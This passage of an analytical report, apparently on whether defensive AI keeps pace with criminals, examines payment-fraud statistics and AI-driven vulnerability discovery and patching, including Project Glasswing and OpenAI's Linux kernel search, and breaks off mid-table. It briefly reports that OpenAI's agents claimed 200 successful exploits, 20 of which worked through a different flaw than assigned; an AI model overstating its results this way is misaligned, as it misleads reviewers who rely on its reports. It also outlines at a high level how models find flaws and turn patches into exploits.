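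Whether defenders kept pace depends on the measure. Worldwide, fraud losses per dollar spent fell slightly after 2015, but total losses rose by 53 percent, from $21.84 billion to $33.41 billion. British card issuers did better. Their losses fell from £618 million in 2016 to £595 million in 2025 even though spending grew, and the fall is larger after adjusting for inflation. But the number of defrauded cards more than doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million. Criminals now take smaller sums from more people. Almost all of these victims get their money back, but they have to go to the trouble of reporting the fraud.

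According to UK Finance's figures, British banks stopped 61 percent of attempted card fraud by value in 2016 and 69 percent in 2025. At the 2016 rate, the fraud attempted in 2025 would have cost about £743 million, so the improvement saved roughly £150 million that year. AI accounts for some unknown part of that saving, because the passcodes and customer warnings introduced over the same period also stop payments. The estimate also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although criminals may try more often when banks block them more often.

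### What chips, passcodes and rules achieved

Differences in fraud rates between countries suggest that ordinary security measures matter a great deal. In 2014, card fraud cost 12.75 cents per $100 in the United States and 3.73 cents elsewhere, according to ATM Marketplace. Robertson said at the time that the best explanation for the gap was America's lack of equipment for chip cards, which are much harder to copy than magnetic-stripe cards.

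Nilson Report's *Issue 1276* (2024) shows that the gap had narrowed to 11.01 cents against 5.08 by 2023. Its remaining explanations are again mostly about rules and equipment. Most countries require a PIN for purchases in shops, and the European Union requires extra checks online, while most American online sellers don't use 3D Secure, a system that lets the card issuer verify the buyer. Americans also shop online more, which accounts for part of the gap. American banks have access to good AI, so their higher losses are hard to attribute to their models.

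British losses to counterfeit cards fell 87 percent between 2016 and 2025, to £4.7 million. UK Finance credits the spread of chip technology around the world, which left criminals with fewer places to use a copied magnetic stripe.

Australia's card fraud rate also fell sharply, by 21 percent between 2018 and 2019. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan 18* (2019) notes that a new industry framework against online card fraud took effect on July 1, 2019. But by 2024 the rate was higher than before the framework, mainly because of online purchases from foreign sellers, where fraud accounted for $12.08 of every $1,000 spent, about 15 times the overall Australian rate. An Australian framework has little control over foreign sellers, and the models that Australian banks ran on these purchases evidently didn't make up for that.

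In Europe, regulators require strong customer authentication for many payments. Customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a code on a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) reports that this still works against the frauds it was designed for, especially on cards. But total payment fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while staying at about 0.002 percent of the value of all payments. This rate is much lower than the card rates above because it includes large transfers between businesses. The series is also short. An earlier release put fraud in 2022 at €4.3 billion, according to NoCash's *ECB* (2024), while The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* gives €3.4 billion for the same year from the newer report, which covers only countries with complete data. Joining the two series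 would therefore show a fall in fraud that may not have happened.

### Whether criminals moved to authorized payments

All the measures so far target unauthorized fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. In authorized fraud, a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money, for example to buy a car that doesn't exist or to invest in a fake fund.

A scoring model has far fewer signs of fraud to detect here, because the real customer is using their own phone and password and will enter the passcode when the bank asks. The receiving account may still look suspicious, for example if it is a week old and has already taken money from six strangers. But many scams begin with small payments, so the payee is familiar by the time the customer sends a large sum. British victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average in 2025.

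UK Finance argues that better authentication and detection push criminals toward scams in which the victim authorizes the payment (The Paypers, *UK Finance*, 2026). If so, authorized losses should tend to rise when unauthorized losses fall.

| Year | Unauthorized losses (£ million) | Authorized losses (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 783.8 | 420.7 |
| 2021 | 730.4 | 583.2 |
| 2022 | 726.9 | 485.2 |
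| 2023 | 708.7 | 459.7 |
| 2024 | 744.2 | 484.0 |
| 2025 | 703.4 | 576.4 |

Unauthorized and authorized fraud losses moved in opposite directions in 2021 and 2025. Both fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024. In the first half of 2026, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), unauthorized losses fell by 2 percent to £343.5 million while authorized losses rose by 22 percent to £316 million. In pounds, the rise in authorized losses was about eight times the fall in unauthorized losses.

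Attempted card fraud, counting both what banks stopped and what they missed, rose from £1.78 billion in 2024 to £1.93 billion in 2025. The totals suggest that scams grew alongside card fraud, rather than that criminals moved from card fraud to scams. They don't rule out such a shift, though, because unauthorized losses might have risen much faster if the banks' defenses hadn't improved. Five annual changes are also very few to judge by.

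The evidence for a shift is stronger within authorized fraud. UK Finance distinguishes two types of scam. In the first, the criminal redirects a payment meant for someone genuine, for example by sending a false invoice or posing as a bank employee on the phone. In the second, the victim means to pay the criminal, believing him to be an honest seller, adviser or partner. Losses from the first type fell every year after 2021, from £284 million that year to £139 million in 2025, while losses from the second rose from £245 million in 2022 to £437 million in 2025.

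Part of the reason may be that British banks run a simple check, comparing the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warning of a mismatch. This can expose a criminal who pretends to be the customer's solicitor, but not one who sells fake holidays under the name on his account. British losses to invoice and chief-executive scams fell by 15 percent in 2025, while American losses to business email compromise, which covers similar crimes, rose.

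Some of the 2025 increase comes from older fraud. UK Finance records a loss when somebody confirms the fraud, so many investment and romance scams in the 2025 total probably started in earlier years.

The same change is visible outside Britain. In the European Economic Area, fraudulent credit transfers rose by 24 percent in 2024 to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4 percent, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Chain Store Age's *Visa* (2026) reports that Visa now ranks scams as the largest category of consumer payment fraud.

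### AI's share of the losses

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of this money AI helped criminals steal. Americans attributed $893 million in losses to AI in 2025, about 5 percent of the cyber fraud losses they reported to the FBI. That share leaves out cases where victims didn't notice the AI, but it may also include cases where a skilled human impersonator deceived people who preferred to blame AI.

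The US Federal Trade Commission, which collects complaints from consumers, recorded $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024, 25 percent more than the year before. The number of reports barely changed, but the share of people who said they had lost money rose from 27 percent to 38 percent. This pattern could result from more convincing scams or from a growing tendency to report scams only after losing money, and the commission's totals can't distinguish between the two.

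In the best-known deepfake case, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call in early 2024 with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were AI-generated, and the employee sent about $25 million to the criminals. That single fraud brought in more than three times what all British victims lost to chief-executive scams in 2025.

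Other data show little sign of a surge in deepfake fraud. British losses to telephone banking fraud fell by 53 percent in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest UK Finance has recorded. They fell even though some banks recognize telephone customers by their voices, a check that voice cloning should weaken. UK Finance calls the voice software effective but adds that fewer people now bank by phone.

Similarly, reports of false identities to Britain's National Fraud Database fell 35 percent in the first half of 2026, although total filings reached a record, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Cifas, the nonprofit that runs the database, says intelligence still points to growing concern about AI-made identities. That concern could be justified despite the drop in reports, because organizations can report only the false identities they notice.

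Claims for defensive AI need the same caution. UK Finance credited better detection technology and public awareness for a 20 percent fall in authorized fraud cases in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025). In the 2026 edition, which includes restated data, that fall is less than half of 1 percent, from 232,427 cases to 231,474.

### Making banks pay

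Customers bore about 85 percent of losses from credit transfer fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. Banks have less reason to prevent scams when they don't cover the losses.

A bank's share of fraud losses could determine whether it gains from using the same detector. In a million transfers with 30 scams among them, the detector that catches 95 percent of scams and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate transfers would raise about 10,000 false alarms. The average British authorized fraud cost about £2,300 in 2025, so the detector would prevent about £66,000 in losses. If the bank bears none of the losses, it gains nothing directly by checking the flagged payments. If it bears half, it can spend up to about £3.30 on each false alarm before the checks cost more than they save it.

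Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to reimburse most victims of authorized fraud, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The receiving bank therefore has a reason to look for mule accounts among its own customers. The rules cover payments of up to £85,000 within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and charities. Victims have 13 months to claim, and banks may deduct up to £100.

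Victims now recover a larger share of their losses. Banks reimbursed 88 percent of the losses that the rules covered in the first year. Across all authorized fraud, including cases outside the rules, the share of money returned rose from 56 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in the first half of 2026.

Total losses rose so much in 2025 that the amount victims didn't get back also rose, from £212 million to £222 million. UK Finance concludes that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud", and wants technology and telephone companies to contribute, since two-thirds of cases in 2025 began online. The banks it represents would save money if others paid, but its point about where scams start is fair, because a social network can remove an advertisement before anyone responds to it, while a bank sees only the payment.

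If the rules gave banks a strong incentive to prevent fraud, losses should have grown more slowly on covered payments than on others. The evidence is mixed. In 2025, losses rose by 40 percent on international transfers and by 37 percent on transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rules cover. They rose by 20 percent on the UK's Faster Payments system, where most covered payments take place. The consumer group Which? (2026) interprets the jump in losses on uncovered transfers as a sign of more sophisticated, AI-driven scams, but criminals moving to payments that banks have less reason to check would explain it at least as well.

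Even so, Faster Payments accounted for more than four-fifths of the total increase, so the rules didn't stop losses from rising where they applied. They may have slowed the rise, but one full year is too short to tell, particularly when many of that year's scams began before the rules took effect.

### Delays and shared data

Australia reduced scam losses without a general duty to reimburse victims. Australians reported losing A$3.1 billion to scams in 2022 and A$2.03 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in 2023 to pool reports from banks, phone companies and the police. During this period, Australian banks agreed to delay or question more risky payments and to check payees' names, and the authorities took down websites that advertised false investments.

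Delaying a suspicious payment gives the victim time to talk to a relative or have second thoughts, which a better fraud score doesn't. An honest customer waits a few hours instead of having the payment refused. Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours. In some British cases, branch staff rather than software took the decisive step, calling the police when they suspected that a customer was being deceived. They did so under a national scheme that prevented losses of £58.8 million in 2025.

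The value of shared data is harder to measure. UK Finance's members exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, but UK Finance attributes only £4.9 million in savings to them, compared with the £1.68 billion of unauthorized fraud that banks stopped. In a trial with a large online platform, shared intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30 percent. Stopping an advertisement may prevent many losses that never appear in a bank's figures.

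Better models are unlikely to explain why Australian scam losses fell by about a quarter in 2024 while authorized fraud losses in Britain rose by 5 percent. BioCatch, which sells software that looks for fraud in the way people type and handle their phones, has customers in both countries. The Nilson Report noted in 2024 that Australian banks had agreed to share intelligence on behavior and devices through the company, which also draws data from nine British institutions. Fraud on Australian cards rose by 20 percent in the same year that scam losses fell.

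## The record of AI finding and fixing software flaws

Software should be one of the easier places for defensive AI to get ahead, because a patched flaw is gone, while a bank that blocks a fraudulent payment may face the same trick an hour later. During 2026, AI companies searched widely used programs for flaws on a much larger scale than before. Anthropic's models alone flagged almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software. Only a small fraction have led to patches, mostly because people still do much of the work after discovery.

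### From a suspected flaw to a released patch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that forges the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to put up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

AI now does most of the searching. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes how Claude reads source code much as a human researcher would, tracing data from one file to another. People choose which programs to search, but OpenAI automated part of that choice when it searched the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of AI agents picked out the code that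 matters for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7 percent of the total. A second group searched that code and found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.

The next step is to find out which suspected flaws are real. OpenAI's agents tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724, or 75 percent, in 30 hours. Other agents then turned the most promising flaws into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had worked through a different flaw from the one assigned. Anthropic gives more of this work to people, using six outside security firms to reproduce suspected flaws and judge how serious they are.

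Reproducing a crash doesn't show whether it is a vulnerability. If a program crashes when its administrator gives it a damaged settings file, the bug is real, but an attacker gains nothing from it because the administrator could have shut the program down anyway. Judging a crash therefore requires knowing whom the program is supposed to trust. The people who know this are usually its maintainers, who look after an open-source project and decide what goes into it.

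One mistake in the code can also produce several findings. The 1,169 working exploits that OpenAI's agents wrote came from only 948 distinct flaws. A company can group its own findings by flaw, but it can't see what others have reported privately. By May, duplicate AI reports had made the Linux kernel's private security list almost unmanageable, according to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development (Linux Stans gives a timeline). The kernel's documentation now tells people to report AI-found flaws publicly, as Linux Compatible's *Linux Kernel 7.1 rc4 Brings Driver Fixes and a Blunt Warning* explains. This lets finders see one another's reports, but it also lets attackers see them.

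Elsewhere, people who find a flaw normally report it to the maintainers in private and publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within that time. A flaw reported on March 1 would become public around May 30, or around April 29 if the maintainers released a patch on March 15.

A model can also draft the patch, but the maintainers still have to decide whether it removes the cause and breaks anything else. In the first weeks of Anthropic's program, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. The wolfSSL project had patched its flaw by late May. After patching a flaw, the maintainers release a new version, which users have to install.

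### What Project Glasswing's figures measure

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to let defenders use Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. About 50 partners search their own software for flaws. They include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Anthropic searches open-source projects.

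The table shows how far the open-source findings had progressed on two dates. The May figures are from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
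| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched by the project | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates the models added about 91 candidates a day, while the firms reviewed about 27. At that pace the firms would need around three years to review the candidates already waiting. The number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three.

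Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers ask for them. These findings made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to write patches.

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and has audited the project several times, gives the harshest account of these numbers. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Its researcher Patrick Garrity says this looks like "a staggering failure".

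His 217 comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, while the 629 in the table comes from its dashboard. The ledger is a list of hashes, which are like fingerprints of the findings. Anthropic publishes a finding's hash early and its details later, so that anyone can check that the details haven't changed in between. The repair rate depends heavily on which count of fixes and which denominator one uses.

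| Divided by | 217 fixes in the ledger | 629 fixes on the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 6,009 confirmed findings | 3.6% | 10.5% |
| 5,087 reported findings | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The first row shows how slowly findings move through the whole process, since nobody outside Anthropic has checked most of the candidates. It is a poor measure of how well maintainers repair flaws, because they can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Dividing by confirmed findings doesn't work well either, because some of the patched flaws went straight to maintainers and never reached the security firms. The last row is the fairest test of repair, and the dashboard's rate in that row doubled from 6 percent in May to 12 percent in November.

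That is still low. In the search model, shared progress never ends up favoring defense if defenders fix in time only half of the flaws they find. Maintainers may still fix many of the more recently reported flaws before attackers find them, but they would have to work much faster to get above half.

The ledger clearly omits many fixes. VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and projects rarely publish a CVE before they have a patch. The ledger also does not show a finding's project or details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the gap. VulnCheck's claim that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November is based on the ledger alone. The dashboard's count rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) had noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to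 Trickle In*.

Many of the 7,349 "public" findings show little more than a hash, a date and a severity rating, so outsiders can't confirm the dashboard's higher count of fixes either. After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

Neither count includes the repairs that partners made in their own code. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic didn't say how many they had fixed. It reported that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, more than three times as many as the open-source projects had patched by November. Those customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who first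 have to receive and understand a stranger's report. The customers have little reason to publish a list of their flaws, so their repairs are harder to verify than the open-source ones.

### Duplicates, withdrawals and rejected reports

By November, Anthropic had marked 1,670 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, together 28 percent of all entries. VulnCheck argues that these numbers cast doubt on Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the findings its security firms reviewed were real. It also sees the duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic held off on disclosing them.

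The second point seems mistaken. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A finding that duplicates somebody else's report counts as withdrawn. Others did sometimes find flaws first. Garrity showed in September that projects had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, but 18 is small compared with 1,670.

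Anthropic's own duplicate reports still took up maintainers' time. By early October, according to Infobae, the company had sent about 5,000 reports without human review. In November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the total was 3,225. Maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports that were duplicates or that Anthropic later withdrew.

VulnCheck is right that the 94.2 percent figure makes the results look better than they are. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug exists, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Both kinds of report are almost useless to a maintainer with little time.

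Results differ most sharply between two assessments of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends model-written reports to open-source projects without human review. Professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version, across 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published scanner reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Curl's developers had earlier reviewed five findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed one vulnerability.

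Professional testers applied Anthropic's criteria in one test, while curl's maintainers decided in the other whether each bug mattered for curl. People have also searched curl's code for years, so it may have few serious flaws left to find. OpenSSL's encryption library is just as heavily examined, but Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation had a much better experience with Anthropic's reports. He called early AI reports "appalling" but rated Anthropic's as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they included a working exploit that an engineer could run at once.

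Security firms also agreed with Claude's severity ratings more often than maintainers did. The firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude to 88 percent of the findings they reviewed. But Garrity found that, among findings maintainers had also rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put only 51.3 percent there. A maintainer who sorted reports by Claude's rating would have to treat nearly all of them as urgent.

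Duplicate finds by different organizations are better news for defenders. When OpenAI finished checking its 948 kernel flaws, ten days after the search began, maintainers had patched 61, patches for 43 more were on the way, and people were reporting and discussing another 299 in public. If these groups don't overlap, they make up 43 percent of the total. Herr, Schneier and Morris found a rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent in records of flaws from before language models. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and OpenAI's own reports may have prompted some of the discussion. Still, the gap suggests that AI systems searching for flaws often find the same ones. If attackers' models do too, each patch will be more likely to remove a flaw that attackers have found.

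### Projects where repair kept up

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release in April fixed 423 security bugs in all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, and Google's Chrome team fixed 1,072 in June. The Chrome team fixed more in 2026 than in the previous eight years combined. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla also patched, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

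These figures show that large teams can repair flaws about as fast as AI companies report them, but they don't measure how many remain. A 2026 model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox in a few weeks, and the next model found 81 serious ones that the earlier searches had missed or that developers had added since.

Mozilla and Google pay engineers to work on their browsers. Staff who receive a report of a flaw can take it directly to the engineers responsible for the code, automated tests warn them if a fix breaks something, and most users get the new version automatically. A small open-source library may have one or two maintainers who work on it in their spare time and can't make the products that contain it adopt a new version.

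The Linux kernel falls in between. It has many paid contributors, but AI-found flaws have strained them. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release has risen from roughly 500 to nearly 2,000. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, said his team was overwhelmed. He estimated in August that a third to a half of 648 patches waiting for the next version were low-priority fixes or cleanups driven by AI.

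In November, Torvalds passed on the first report that fixes were arriving faster than new bug reports in one part of the kernel. The claim came from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, which lets users run small, checked programs inside the kernel. Torvalds gave no counts, but wrote that this "sounds lovely if true" and that most other parts of the kernel probably hadn't reached that point.

If the claim holds, BPF's backlog is shrinking. With 200 open reports, 30 new ones a week and 40 repaired a week, the maintainers would clear the list in 20 weeks. But reports can also slow down because people tire of sending them, or because the latest models have found all the flaws they can and better models haven't arrived yet. OpenAI is still sending its kernel findings in batches, and a large batch could make the backlog grow again for a while.

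Linux Stans suggests a plausible reason why BPF improved first. Chris Mason, an engineer at Meta, has for some time run AI review on new BPF code before it enters the kernel, so some bugs are caught before anyone has to report them. Many of Starovoitov's fixes also come with a test that fails if the bug returns. Both practices mean fewer new flaws get into the kernel. Small projects could copy them cheaply if somebody has time to set them up and read the results.

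Most of the outside help so far does not pay for maintainers' time. The Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers sort and repair the many flaws being reported. Spread evenly over the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November, that would be about $18,000 each, perhaps a month or two of an engineer's pay. Anthropic announced a larger sum in August, $35 million, but in credits for using its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits help projects that are short of computing, but maintainers mostly need more time. The OSS Scanner doesn't meet that need either, since Anthropic intends it for teams that can already keep up with serious, verified reports.

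### Tools that write the patch

If people are the bottleneck, one remedy is to have AI write the patches, as OpenAI did for all 948 flaws it found in the Linux kernel. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI gives the model the relevant source code and tells it to match the style of nearby code, run automatic checks on the patch and look for variants of the same flaw elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers review every patch before sending it to the kernel's maintainers, who review it again.

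Claude Security produces instructions for a targeted patch, which the user opens in Anthropic's programming tool to work through the change. Google DeepMind's CodeMender drafts patches and tests them before people review them. When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, it said the system had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in about six months.

All these figures come from the companies that make the tools. A patch that a project's maintainers accept has passed one independent check, because they know the code and will have to maintain it. But acceptance doesn't prove that a patch is correct, since maintainers under pressure may approve one that only looks right. The counts also don't include patches that maintainers had to rewrite.

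The best independent evidence still comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose reviewers rejected 46 of 110 AI-written patches that had passed automatic tests. Those patches came from a model of early 2025, so the tools of late 2026 are probably more accurate, though how much more is unknown. Even if only 5 percent of OpenAI's 948 patches were wrong, the kernel would have about 47 flaws that its maintainers believed they had fixed.

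Reviewing patches also takes time. At the pace of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers, checking 948 patches would take about 17 person-weeks. OpenAI could easily pay for that, and a single kernel subsystem might manage it, but most volunteer projects could not.

It is hard to tell how widely AI-written patches have spread. Tom's Hardware describes the recent BPF fixes as AI-written, but TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* said in August that AI tools review the kernel's code and people write the fixes. Kernel contributors used to be able to disclose AI help with a tag, but only about 10 percent of the changes in version 7.3 carried it, and the maintainers dropped it in October.

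### Many disclosures, few known attacks

The number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google research summarized in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's researchers saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months (17.6 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (10.6 a month). They observed attacks on only about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

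About 100,000 CVEs had been published in 2026 by mid-November, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. That is six times Google's rate. The two companies evidently use different sources or standards of proof, and Google doesn't record everything that VulnCheck counts as an attack.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit falls whenever disclosures grow faster than attacks, even if attacks are growing too, so a falling share would not by itself show that defenders are coping. If attackers exploit 50 of 5,000 disclosed flaws one year and 60 of 10,000 the next, the share drops from 1 percent to 0.6 percent even though attackers are exploiting ten more flaws. The number of CVEs also depends on how readily projects assign them. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* cites Google's example of the Linux kernel, which accounted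 for about 5,000 CVEs between January 2025 and August 2026, though Google saw attackers exploit no kernel zero days in that period.

The number of flaws attackers use is the better measure of whether defense is keeping pace with offense, and by Google's count it rose by two-thirds. But this number doesn't measure harm, because one flaw in a popular firewall can open thousands of companies to attack, while another may give a spy access to a single embassy.

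Another possibility is that attackers haven't yet made much use of AI to find new flaws. Exploited zero days rose only from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam suggests that either AI models aren't yet good enough to find many important zero days, or attackers are finding many and keeping them secret. He thinks the second is less likely, because so many defenders are searching with the same tools.

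His first explanation looks weaker after OpenAI's kernel search, which produced 948 working exploits at about $1,280 each. Many criminal groups could afford a few at that price. Not all of them have a model as good as OpenAI's, but they can download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to TechSpot, it had already helped people find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

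Attackers may not need more zero days. Subtracting the zero days from Google's totals leaves roughly 2.6 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 6.6 a month in 2026 that were already public when attackers first used them. These flaws account for somewhat more than half of the overall increase. Google's researchers think AI may be helping attackers exploit them. A patch shows which lines of code the developers changed, and a model can compare the old version with the new one, work out what was wrong, and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. As long as enough organizations are slow to update, this is easier than searching for a new flaw. If they are right, every AI-assisted fix also helps attackers target machines that haven't been updated.

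Incomplete detection could also hide many attacks. An attack gets into these counts only if somebody notices the intrusion, works out which flaw the intruder used and tells others. That is hardest for flaws like those OpenAI found in the kernel, which attackers use after they are already inside a machine. An investigator may find the stolen password that let the intruder in but never learn how the intruder then took full control. Google's failure to see any zero-day attacks on the kernel is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Detections can also come in bursts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that exploited zero days jumped to 22 in August, twice the monthly average.

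The same ambiguity affects the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it attributed to the company and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. At VulnCheck's overall rate, the expected number is about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so the shortfall is weak evidence at best that attackers use these flaws less often. The count also doesn't distinguish flaws that no attacker wanted from flaws that defenders patched before any attacker discovered them, and it would be zero if Glasswing worked perfectly.

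None of the three explanations accounts for all the evidence. The rise in attacks on already public flaws is hard to reconcile with the idea that defenders are coping, and the modest rise in zero days doesn't fit the idea that attackers are rapidly pulling ahead with AI. The numbers best support the view that finding flaws no longer limits either side very much.

Google's researchers call attacks on AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet a trend. Their main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, which lets technicians control computers remotely. A defensive AI agent from the company Hacktron found the flaw, which let an outsider run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week. The defensive AI had found the flaw first, but that protected only the customers who installed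 the fix within days.

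## How quickly institutions adopt defensive AI

The outcome of the BeyondTrust case depended on adoption. The parity argument assumes that defenders use AI in time and in the places where attacks occur. An institution can do this by running AI itself, for example to watch its network for intruders, or by installing patches that somebody else's AI helped to find or write. Many institutions seem to be better at running AI than at installing patches.

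### What surveys show

According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 77 percent of organizations have adopted AI for cybersecurity. The main uses, none of which involves installing patches, are detecting phishing (52 percent), responding to intrusions and other anomalies (46 percent) and analyzing user behavior (40 percent).

The 77 percent figure probably overstates adoption worldwide. The World Economic Forum kept 804 of the 873 responses it received from 99 countries between August 25 and October 1, 2025. The respondents included senior executives, academics, and government cybersecurity leaders, who are more likely than most people to work somewhere with a security team. They also described their own organizations, and "adopted AI" could mean anything from a mail filter to agents that repair code.

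The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned with the Home Office, found that only 31 percent of businesses were using, adopting or actively considering AI for any purpose. The 2,112 businesses surveyed are representative of the country, so most are small. Many of the other 69 percent probably use defensive AI without knowing it, because their email provider runs an AI filter for them.

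In the same survey, 34 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, compared with 32 percent a year earlier. Among 1,085 charities, 20 percent had one. DSIT doesn't list the change for businesses among the year's increases, and a two-point difference in samples of this size could easily be chance. Over the same year, the share of businesses that required two-factor authentication rose from 40 to 47 percent. The increase may have been clearer for two-factor authentication because a firm can switch it on once but has to keep installing updates.

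Some firms ignore their patching policy, and others have no policy but use laptops that update automatically, so the share of firms with a policy doesn't show how many install patches. The answers came from the person most responsible for cybersecurity at each business, and in the smallest businesses only 3 percent of these people worked in IT. More than a fifth of the businesses didn't know whether they had cyber insurance, so their answers about patching may not be reliable either.

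So far, slow adoption hasn't led to a visible surge in attacks on British businesses. In the same survey, 43 percent reported a breach or attack in the past year, unchanged from the previous year and down from 50 percent two years earlier. The share that reported ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, fell from 3 percent to 1 percent. These figures include only attacks that businesses noticed and were willing to report, and the interviews ended in December 2025, about four months before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

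### The time to exploit and the time to patch

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Some of the best data on how quickly users install patches are about these flaws, which organizations have more reason to patch than any others.

The telecommunications company Verizon analyzes patching in its annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The first two rows of the table come from SecurityWeek's account of the report, and the third comes from CISO Platform's. The last row comes from *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records.

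| Flaws in CISA's catalog | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
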